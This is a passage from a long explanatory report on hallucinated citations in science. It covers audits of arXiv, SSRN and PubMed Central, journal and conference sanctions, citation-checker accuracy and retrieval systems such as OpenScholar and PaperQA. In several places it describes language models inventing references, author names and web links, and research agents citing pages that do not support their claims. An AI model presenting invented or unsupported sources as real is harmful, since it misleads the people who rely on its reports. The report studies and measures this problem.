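The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues think the delay may reflect the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply citations as well as prose. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued through December. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August total.

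They regard this as a lower bound, mainly because the method checks only titles. A reference with a real title and invented authors passes. An invented work that several papers have already cited also passes, because of the rule in step 4. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that the rate of ordinary errors has not changed since 2022. If authors now cite more works that the databases don't cover or haven't yet indexed, some of the excess references are real.

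I would be a mistake to put most of the rise down to that, though.

Across arXiv's subfields, hallucination rates rise with the estimated use of language models in writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds among individual papers. Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that this evidence about groups of papers doesn't establish that a model wrote any particular reference.

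The invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues infer that authors typically take a mixture of real and invented suggestions from a model without checking them all.

### Who cites invented papers, and who gets the credit

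The method does not identify individual references as invented, so Zhao and colleagues used probabilities to study the authors. If the unmatched share in a given month is twice its earlier level, each unmatched reference from that month has a 50% probability of being hallucinated. They weighted the references by this probability and compared the papers with others from the same field and period.

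Less experienced researchers cite more invented work. Last authors on the affected papers had 62% fewer earlier publications than the comparison group on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented citations. By 2025 the affected authors had largely caught up in output. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to language models helping inexperienced or careless researchers write more papers. Ordinary career growth could explain part of it, since people with few publications in 2022 had more room to increase their output.

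Many of the names in the invented references belong to nobody. Names in these references are 22% less likely than those in real references to match a researcher's profile. The people who do match are prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. This fits the evidence that models recall famous names best. The invented references also name men more often, by 6.4 percentage points. Real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent researchers, so models may be shifting credit through accurate citations too.

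### The Lancet audit

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for individual cases instead. For *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, they scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in those papers, they audited the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed database.

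A program compared each reference with the record its identifier pointed to and flagged mismatches. Filters then removed mismatches caused by formatting, and Claude 3.5 Haiku screened out references that were garbled but recognisable. The program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and otherwise as an error, because it had the wrong identifier.

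This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from January to mid-February 2026 it was one in 277. Three reviewers examined 500 entries without knowing the program's verdicts, and estimated that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were. The researchers did not measure how many fabricated references it missed.

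Most of the affected papers, 91%, had only one or two fabricated references. In an extreme case, a 2025 paper on a technique in urological surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the program checked did not exist. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. That matters because doctors and the writers of clinical guidelines often rely on reviews. Language models may not be responsible for all the fabrications. Eleven papers in one surgical journal shared the same two authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total, which suggests a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts.

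### Why the two audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The rates differ even more. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references are hallucinated, which at about 51 references per paper comes to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the 51 per 10,000 papers that Topaz and colleagues found in the last quarter of 2025.

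Most of the difference is probably because the Lancet audit relied on PubMed identifiers, while Zhao and colleagues searched by title. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. Presumably a model invented the number, or a publisher's software attached the closest match. Any fabricated reference without an identifier was among the 23% that the audit left out.

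The audits also treat doubtful cases differently. Topaz and colleagues excluded any reference they could trace to a real work, even if the reference badly distorted the title. Zhao and colleagues might count the same reference as unmatched, so their total may include some corrupted references to real works. It may also include some real works that no database lists, if authors cite such works more often than they did before 2022.

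Both audits could be roughly right. If nearly all fabricated references lack an identifier, an overall rate of 0.27% would mean that about 1.2% of the references Topaz and colleagues excluded were fabricated. That is high but not absurd, given the 1.91% on SSRN. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is the better guide to the size of the problem, but it doesn't show editors which papers to correct. The Lancet audit provides a list for that. Both audits found a sharp rise from mid-2024.

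### What gets through review

Moderators at the preprint server arXiv reject papers they consider unsuitable. In 30,981 rejected manuscripts, Zhao and colleagues found that the hallucination rate had reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators were not checking reference lists, so papers with invented references must tend to have other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation.

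Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The figure covers only preprints that journals accepted, so it excludes any that reviewers rejected because of their references. Journal prestige gives limited protection, since rates were markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the highest impact and markedly higher in the lowest tenth, but showed no consistent trend in between.

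Experts in language models miss invented references too. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations from at least 53 of the accepted papers, about 1%. Russinovich and colleagues, cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), found at least two likely fabricated references in roughly 5% of 2025 papers from NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security. The 1% is a minimum, and the 5% includes likely cases and a second conference, so the true figure for NeurIPS may well lie between them.

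Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all papers from the main language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, for 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one reference to a non-existent work, and half of these were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These counts include some corrupted references, such as a real title with an entirely wrong list of authors.

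In a survey for *GhostCite*, 23 of 30 reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Among authors, 39 of 94 said they copy reference records into their papers without checking them. The samples are small, but the answers help explain why fabricated references survive into published papers at the rates they do.

Invented references that aren't caught can also make later ones harder to detect. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication, so someone who looks up a fabricated title may find an entry for it.

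### Bans and rejections

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote in a post quoted by FlowingData (2026) that every author is fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced. A single offence is enough if there is incontrovertible evidence, which can include a hallucinated reference. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the penalty, and authors can appeal.

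Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that after the one-year suspension, some authors will still have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration instead of suspending everyone. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

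Conferences mostly respond to fabricated references with desk rejection, which means rejecting a paper without review. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics. ACL (2026) rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, after software flagged their references and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. Their authors have to resubmit through the normal process. EMNLP has arranged for GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, to screen every reference in every submission. One unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and may bar all the paper's authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

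Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit, as The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, that it sends manuscripts back to their authors when references are doubtful. It usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small share of the citations or the integrity of the whole manuscript. PLOS was still exploring options for screening. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent and a journal is not the body that judges it.

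Journals and publishers vary in how they respond to fabricated references. In May 2026 the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about academic freedom with several non-existent references. Taylor & Francis retracted the editorial in November after the editors failed to explain the references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature journal cites a non-existent *Nature* article and attributes that article to a co-founder of Retraction Watch. The journal had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

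### Retraction or correction?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Authors accept responsibility for the whole paper when they sign it, and the prospect of retraction might make them check.

David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, disagrees. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), he says the decision should depend on how the reference supports the results. Topaz similarly would retract papers whose conclusions depend on fabricated references, but thinks correction may be more proportionate when one or two are incidental to the findings. He believes many of these cases are honest mistakes by people who did not verify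 a model's output.

They disagree partly about what retraction is for. Resnik and Topaz use it to withdraw findings that readers can no longer trust, and a trial's results don't change because its introduction cites a paper that doesn't exist. Bauchner and Rivara also want to influence how authors behave. Another argument for their side is that authors who cite an invented paper can't have read it, so readers have a reason to doubt the parts of their work that can't be checked. The strength of that reason depends on how often careless citation goes with careless research. The high rate among arXiv's rejected manuscripts suggests some connection, but nobody has measured it for published results.

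Some researchers think even a correction is excessive. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes a colleague who compares hallucinated references to typos that leave a paper's conclusions intact. The comparison works for an inessential citation in an introduction, but not for a review article, whose conclusions rest on the papers it cites.

Bauchner and Rivara's rule would apply to all 2,810 papers flagged in the Lancet audit, of which only 246 have three or more fabricated references. Someone would also have to confirm each case by hand, as ACL did, because at 91% precision about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are probably not fabrications. If a paper has only one flagged reference, its authors could lose the publication because of such an error.

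## How do citation checkers work, and what do they miss?

A citation checker is a program that looks up every reference in a manuscript or reference list and reports which ones match a real publication. Conferences already run these programs on thousands of submissions. In tests, the best catch more than 90% of fabricated references. But fabricated references are rare in real manuscripts, so even a good checker usually flags more real references than fabricated ones.

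### One reference, step by step

A real manuscript cites "ATOM3D: Tasks on molecules in three dimensions" as a 2021 conference paper with ten authors. The paper exists, but it has thirteen authors, and seven of the ten names in the citation are not among them. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, use this corrupted reference to compare several checkers with their own, which is also called CiteAnchor. Most checkers would handle it in roughly these steps:

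1. The checker finds the reference list in the PDF and splits it into entries, rejoining any that run across a column or page break.
2. It parses each entry into fields, such as title, authors, venue and year. It also notes whether the author list ends in "et al." This one does not, so the ten names ought to be the full list.
3. It searches scholarly databases such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and then the open web if the databases have no match. The title leads straight to ATOM3D.
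4. It compares the fields by fixed rules, which ignore harmless differences such as capital letters. The title matches, but only three of the ten authors do. The database record is a 2020 preprint, which is no cause for concern, since many papers appear as preprints before a conference publishes them.
5. If the rules don't settle the matter, a language model weighs the evidence. Unfamiliar names are sometimes nicknames or other spellings of the right people. Here they belong to other people.
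6. It gives a verdict, in this case that the authors are wrong. CiteAnchor also supplies the correct reference if the evidence points to exactly one work.

CiteTracer, the checker that Li and colleagues built, settles about 65% of references with stored records and fixed rules, and leaves the rest to language models. That last part is where the ATOM3D reference slipped through. Shi and colleagues built a checker to go with their CiteAudit test set, under the same name. When Tong and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna as its language model, it accepted the reference and put the discrepancy down to truncated or differing records. They also put the question to GPT-5.6 Luna directly, with and without web search, and both times it wrongly replied that the authors matched. CiteAnchor rejected the reference and found the right record. (They picked the example to illustrate failures of the other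 methods, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.)

A checker can also go wrong without any help from a language model's judgement. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a tool on the website AtomGPT that gives each reference a score out of 100:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

Each term scores, from 0 to 100, how well the reference matches the closest record in Semantic Scholar. The author term is the percentage of cited authors whose surnames appear in that record. A reference scoring at least 80 counts as verified, one from 60 to 79 as partial, and anything lower as likely hallucinated. The ATOM3D reference would get 100 for its title and 30 for its authors. If the venue also matched, the total would be 82.5, and the tool would label the reference verified even though most of its authors are wrong. The result would be the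 same if the parser failed to find a venue, because the formula then uses the title score in place of the venue score.

### What the tests measured

The published results look good on the whole, but they come from very different tests:

| Checker | Test set | Who built the test set | Bad references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 2,450 synthetic references | CiteTracer's developers | 1,154 of 1,156 | 34 of 1,023 |
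| CiteTracer | 957 fabrications from rejected submissions | CiteTracer's developers, from conference chairs' verdicts | 929 of 957 | none in the set |
| CiteAudit | 3,356 references from manuscripts and public records | CiteAudit's developers | 444 of 467 | 149 of 2,889 |
| CiteAnchor | the same 3,356 | CiteAudit's developers | 378 of 467 | 54 of 2,889 |
| AtomGPT detector | 100 fabrications from NeurIPS 2025 | GPTZero | 94 of 100 | none in the set |
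| Five open tools | 104 references from three documents | Badalova and Mayr | 18 to 32 of 33 | 20 to 53 of 71 |

CiteTracer sorts references by 12 codes. Three cover correct references, including ones with abbreviated names or shortened author lists. Six cover errors in the title, authors, venue, year, identifier or minor details such as page numbers. The other three cover doubtful cases, the "potential" category. To build the synthetic set, Li and colleagues took real references from databases and had a language model alter them, usually in a single field. CiteTracer gave the right code to 97.1% of the 2,450 references, counting the three codes for correct references as one. The remaining 271 references in the set are doubtful cases, and it put all of them in the "potential" category.

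The 957 real-world fabrications come from rejected conference papers, 807 from ICLR 2026 and 150 from a conference that Li and colleagues don't name. CiteTracer labeled 97.1% of them hallucinated and the other 28 doubtful, so it accepted none. But the set contains no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would also have done well. The AtomGPT detector's result has the same limitation.

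Both sets may also have a selection effect. GPTZero's software flagged all 100 of the NeurIPS fabrications before a person confirmed them. Fabrications that such software tends to miss never got into the test, so I expect the rate for fabrications in general to be below 94%. Of the 94, 66 scored as likely hallucinated and 28 only as partial.

Neralla and colleagues also found that the fabrications had an average title score of 62 but an average author score of only 8. The author score is therefore much better at revealing fabrications, yet the formula gives it less than half the weight of the title score. All six missed fabrications had titles that closely matched a real paper's. For two of them, the parser had found no authors, so the formula also used the title score as the author score.

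### False alarms depend on the test

CiteTracer wrongly flagged 3.3% of the real references as hallucinated when it received them as BibTeX, which already separates the fields, and 6.8% when it read the same references from a PDF. The error rate is probably even higher on actual manuscripts. The real references in the set come from Crossref, DBLP and other databases that CiteTracer searches, so there was nearly always a matching record to find, whereas manuscripts also cite works that none of these databases hold.

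CiteAudit shows how much a checker's false alarm rate can depend on the test set. Shi and colleagues made one set by altering clean database records and another by collecting references from manuscripts and public repositories. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%. GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that their generated errors resemble natural ones. They may be right about the fakes, but the real references were clearly much harder to verify in the second set.

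Two of the comparisons include Hallucinator, an open tool that searches more than ten databases. When Li and colleagues gave it real references as BibTeX, it wrongly flagged 3% of them. It wrongly flagged 17% of the real references it could read from PDFs. In Badalova and Mayr's test, it flagged 28 of 71 real references (39%).

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools, none of which they had built, so theirs is the most independent comparison. RefChecker caught the most problematic references, 32 of 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 real ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the 33. The ranking could easily change in another test, because this one used so few references and 65 of them came from one document. It seems safer to conclude that none of the five was close to reliable enough to use without a person checking its output.

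A checker's results also depend on the language model it uses. CiteAudit caught 444 of the 467 bad references with Gemini 3 Flash, 361 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 222 with a smaller open model that a conference could run on its own computers. CiteAnchor caught about as many with the open model (384) as with GPT-5.6 Luna (378), but its false alarms rose from 54 with Luna to 128 with the open model.

### Why most flags are wrong

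Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 references, of which 0.3% are fabricated, close to what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central and arXiv. If the checker catches 97% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, it flags 291 fabricated references (97% of 300) and 997 real ones (1% of 99,700). Only about 23% of its flags are correct.

In general, if a share *b* of references is fabricated, and the checker catches a share *s* of these and has a false alarm rate *f*, the share of its flags that are right is

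bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When fabricated references are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the share of fabrications caught. Catching every fabricated reference instead of 97% would add nine true alarms, whereas halving the false alarm rate would remove about 500 false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

None of the rates in the table is that low. With CiteAnchor's rates, 12% of flags would be right, compared with 8% for CiteTracer, even with BibTeX input, and 5% for CiteAudit. In CiteAudit's own test, 75% of its flags were right, but 14% of the references were bad. These calculations are a little too harsh, because manuscripts also contain corrupted references, and flagging those is useful to the author even though they weren't invented.

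Automatically rejecting every paper with a flagged reference would be a mistake. If a paper has 50 references, all of them real, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one flag is 39%. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions. At that rate, automatic rejection would have removed more than 7,000 papers with no fabricated references. The conference rejected 779 papers without review, for violations of every kind. Requiring two flags would cut the 39% to about 9%, but it would also let through most papers with a single fabricated reference, which are a large part of the problem. In practice, false alarms would cluster in some papers, so many authors would get none, while others, such as historians who cite archives and old books, would get them repeatedly.

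The same numbers are quite encouraging for human review. Someone has to look at 1,288 references instead of 100,000, and only nine fabrications remain among the 98,712 that the checker passed. Tong and colleagues estimate that CiteAnchor costs about $12 for 3,356 references, or roughly $360 for 100,000. Most of the expense is people's time. In computing education, the researchers behind *Testing Our Foundations* still had to search for 464 candidates by hand after automatic matching.

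ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026 both passed flagged references to human reviewers. Li and colleagues also want a person to verify each flag before any editorial decision, and warn against treating a bibliographic error as evidence of misconduct. ICLR likewise used software that detects AI-written text to choose papers for its area chairs to examine.

Citation checkers can greatly reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they flag a reference. The Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues flagged a reference only if its identifier was wrong and its title could not be traced, and it raised only about four false alarms per million references. However, this stricter standard misses an unknown number of fabrications.

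Checkers are also much more useful earlier, when an author has just received a reference list from a chatbot. If 20% of the references on such lists are fabricated, 96% of the example checker's flags would be correct.

### Real works that look invented

Many false alarms occur because the databases don't contain the cited work. A thesis in a university library, for example, can easily be missing from every database that a checker searches. Zhao and colleagues expect to miss works from niche venues, and note that non-English journals are a common source of false alarms. In some fields, references leave out the title, so a checker can't search for it. Topaz and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by excluding references without a PubMed identifier, which were mostly to websites, books and grey literature (reports and similar works that no regular publisher issued).

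The test sets provide little evidence about how well checkers handle books, web pages and other sources besides papers. Tong and colleagues re-examined 423 of the bad references in CiteAudit's set, and only 4 cited books, while another 31 cited web pages, datasets, software or technical reports. CiteAnchor uses different rules for these types. It searches Google Books for a book, and for a web page it follows the address and doesn't require the page to name an author. When the same rules were applied to every type, its F1 score, a combined measure of catching bad references and sparing real ones, fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

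Very recent papers are also hard to check, because a database may take weeks to index a paper, and the title, year and venue can change between the preprint and the published version. Models also fabricate recent references more often than old ones. So when a checker can't find a paper from the last few months, the reference could easily be either real or fabricated, and often the only way to decide is to look on the journal's or the authors' site.

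A checker can fail to find even a well-indexed paper if it parses the reference incorrectly. Li and colleagues found that a parser based on fixed rules got 85.6% of author lists right, while a language model working from the same text got 98.2%. Adding an image of the entry raised accuracy on titles from 96.5% to 98.5%. But a language model can parse the same reference differently on different occasions, so the AtomGPT detector can give two verdicts on one reference. The detector also relies entirely on Semantic Scholar, which limits how many searches a user can make. If a search returns nothing because the detector has reached that limit, the reference scores zero, as it would if the paper did not exist.

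### Invented works that look real

A fabricated reference becomes harder to detect once other pages repeat it. In another example from Tong and colleagues, a reference to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models" gives an arXiv number that belongs to a different paper. No bibliographic record has the cited title. CiteAudit accepted the reference anyway, pointing to a web page that showed the same title and authors. CiteAnchor rejected it because it requires a record of the work itself and doesn't count pages that merely contain the citation.

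That rule works only while the databases don't list papers that do not exist. Google Scholar already lists some among its "[CITATION]" entries, which are for works found only in reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes one with 43 citations and notes that such references existed before language models. CiteAudit and CiteAnchor both search Google Scholar, so they have to distinguish these entries from real records.

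An invented reference can also end up on a real researcher's record. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the cited work, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

Invented authors are a newer form of the problem. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked language models to make up scientists and found that each family of models repeatedly produced the same few names. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its answers to one set of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to produce "Elena Vasquez", and when the prompt called for two people, it paired that name with "Marcus Chen" 23% of the time. The researchers then looked for these names in academic records.

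Brzozowski and Chung found the largest group on Zenodo, a repository run by CERN that gives every upload a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* notes that anyone with a free account can create a DOI there. They searched Zenodo for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 records attributed to them. The records are dated between 2020 and 2023, but nearly all of their DOIs date from March and April 2026. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although they had not searched for her name.

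The names alone would be weak evidence of mass production, since real people have them too, and most of the other frequent authors on Zenodo don't have names that any model is known to produce often. The non-existent journals, the false dates and the pace of about 25 uploads a day for two months are stronger evidence.

As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar, one of the main databases that checkers use, had not yet indexed any of the 1,655 records. But it did list two papers by "Elara Voss", the name OpenAI's models generate most often, and one of them had a valid DOI. CiteAnchor also queries DataCite, the registry that holds the Zenodo papers' DOIs, so it can find those papers without Semantic Scholar.

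A reference to one of these papers could pass every comparison of fields, because the uploader supplied the title, authors, journal and date in the record. The match would be correct in the sense that the document exists. To catch the deception, a checker would have to examine the record as well as the reference. Brzozowski and Chung list three signs it could look for: a journal that isn't in Crossref, a DOI registered years after the claimed publication date, and no link to a publisher's version.

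## Does giving the model real papers solve the problem?

Citation checkers examine references that a model has already written. Retrieval gives the model real papers before it writes, so it can copy a reference instead of recalling it. This almost eliminates fabricated references, but it is much less effective against unsupported citations and can't help with a paper that the search misses.

### From a question to a cited answer

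OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and several other institutions, answers research questions from a collection of 45 million open-access papers. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe how it works, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. Suppose the student asks whether turbine noise affects the breeding of barn owls:

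1. *Preparing the collection.* The developers have already split every paper into blocks of 250 words. A small model has turned each block into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. *Writing the queries.* The system turns the student's question into an embedding too. A language model also writes keywords, because Semantic Scholar's search service handles long questions badly.
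3. *Searching.* The system takes the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It adds the ten most-cited papers that Semantic Scholar returns for each keyword search, and ten results from a web search of academic sites.
4. *Ranking.* A second model reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. The system also takes citation counts into account, keeps at most three passages per paper, and puts the best ten in the language model's input.
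5. *Writing.* The model drafts an answer, with numbers that point to the passages it used.
6. *Checking.* The model writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally it looks for statements that need a citation and lack one, and adds a supporting passage.

Citation counts affect both the search and the ranking, which puts little-cited work at a disadvantage. The county ecologist's study from the owl example might never reach the model.

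PaperQA2, from the research organisation FutureHouse, lets the model decide the order of the steps. The model can change its keywords after seeing search results, and follow citations from one paper to another. A language model also summarises each of the top 30 passages with the question in mind, and the final answer draws on the best summaries. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell significantly when they removed the summaries or fixed the order of the steps.

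### Fewer invented references, better citations

Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, answer literature questions from memory and list the papers it relied on. About 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine did not exist. OpenScholar's model, which has only 8 billion parameters, cited only papers that exist. The design almost guarantees this, because the model cites a paper by writing only a number, and every number points to a passage that the system retrieved.

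To see whether the citations were any good, they measured two things. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that have one and get support from it. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement and are needed there. The F1 score combines the two, and is high only if both are high. The scores below are for questions that require several papers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

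| System | Computer science | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 31.1 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o with the full OpenScholar process | 39.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar's own model | 47.9 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

The scores near zero make the improvement look slightly larger than it is. When GPT-4o answered from memory, the researchers checked its real references only against their abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. The other scores are probably also too low, because a sentence fails if the citation that supports it is in the next sentence. Asai and colleagues warn that this rule may underestimate accuracy. They consider OpenScholar's citations on par with those of human experts.

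The choice of passages mattered more than the final citation check. Removing the ranking step lowered the computer-science score of OpenScholar with GPT-4o from 39.5 to 22.9, while removing the citation check lowered it to 30.6. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model gave worse answers, with worse citations, when it received more than ten passages.

The best evidence in favour of retrieval comes from a comparison with human writers. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles on 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements from the two sets without knowing which set each came from. In PaperQA2's articles, 13.5% of the statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% on Wikipedia. Of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements, 12 contradicted or went beyond their sources, and 10 were probably correct but cited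 the wrong source or one that was too broad. People make this error too, and a fair test of a model should take that into account. However, Wikipedia is a lower standard than a specialist's review, and a gene article is more routine to write than a review of a disputed question.

It is unclear how much the newest version has improved on this. White, Braza and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing PaperQA3* that accuracy rose by 15% to 45% over PaperQA2 on several benchmarks, but they give no rate of unsupported citations. PaperQA3 can read figures and tables, which removes one limitation of earlier systems. For example, the effect of removing one component of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, appears in a figure of the original paper but not in its text, so a system that reads only text could retrieve the right paper and still miss the answer.

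### What retrieval leaves in place

A review can describe every paper it cites accurately and still mislead because of the papers it leaves out. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, gave a model 280 papers on changing food systems, and its selection overlapped by only 20% with the researchers' own. The model wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review from its selection, but a critical review that paid attention to power when given the researchers' selection and the same prompt. Nobody had asked for either slant, and someone who read only one review would not know that the other was possible.

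A model can also fail to use the papers it retrieves. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that a model looking for research gaps may summarise material from its training data instead of the papers it has been given. The summary can still look grounded because it can cite the retrieved papers.

Invented links, which Rao and colleagues found in every search-equipped system they tested, may have a similar cause. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which the researchers take as a sign that these models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers, the share of failed links dropped from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. A smaller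 model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

Asking for a revision can make the citations worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how deep research agents revise their own reports. After one agent, Sonar, reflected on its drafts, 68% of its reports had no citations. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims per report.

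### How to test whether a source supports a claim

A program can check whether the cited sources support an answer. It splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its cited sources, and has a language model judge whether those sources *entail* the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the sources are. Suppose a model writes that owls avoid roosting near turbines and raise fewer young there, and cites Okoro's count of roosting owls, a study invented for this example. The count may support the claim about roosting, but it can't support the claim about young because it didn't measure how many the owls raised.

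A yes-or-no verdict would hide that difference. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), an entry in a competition for such programs, labels each citation as directly supporting the claim, overstated, related only by topic, or irrelevant, and picks out the paragraphs that justify the label. *CompareDR* (2026) uses a prompt to judge separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the evidence as a whole does. If another paper shows that owls near turbines raise fewer young, the claim is true but the citation of Okoro is still wrong. A source the program could not open counts as insufficient material, not as a contradiction.

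Pairing claims with sources is hard because one citation at the end of a paragraph may cover four sentences or only the last. Programs handle this differently, so the same report can get quite different scores. The judges, usually large language models, also make mistakes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that their program's labels matched those of graduate students for 76% of the 50 sentences compared. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that small specialised models can match large ones as judges at a fraction of the cost.

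### How often the citations fail

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as deep research agents on questions that need many sources. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, the page was on topic, and the page supported the claim. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini did worst.

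The last test is strict. A claim fails if the judge is uncertain, and the program scores each source separately, so two papers that support a claim only together both fail. The judge of relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of support had the same limit, it would have missed anything further down. So the true rates of support are probably higher than measured, though the strictness can't easily explain the differences between models.

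More searching lowered the share of claims that passed. With at most two tool calls (searches or similar steps), 79% of GPT-5.4's claims passed, compared with 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% with two calls to 58% with 150. Nearly all the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support in full.

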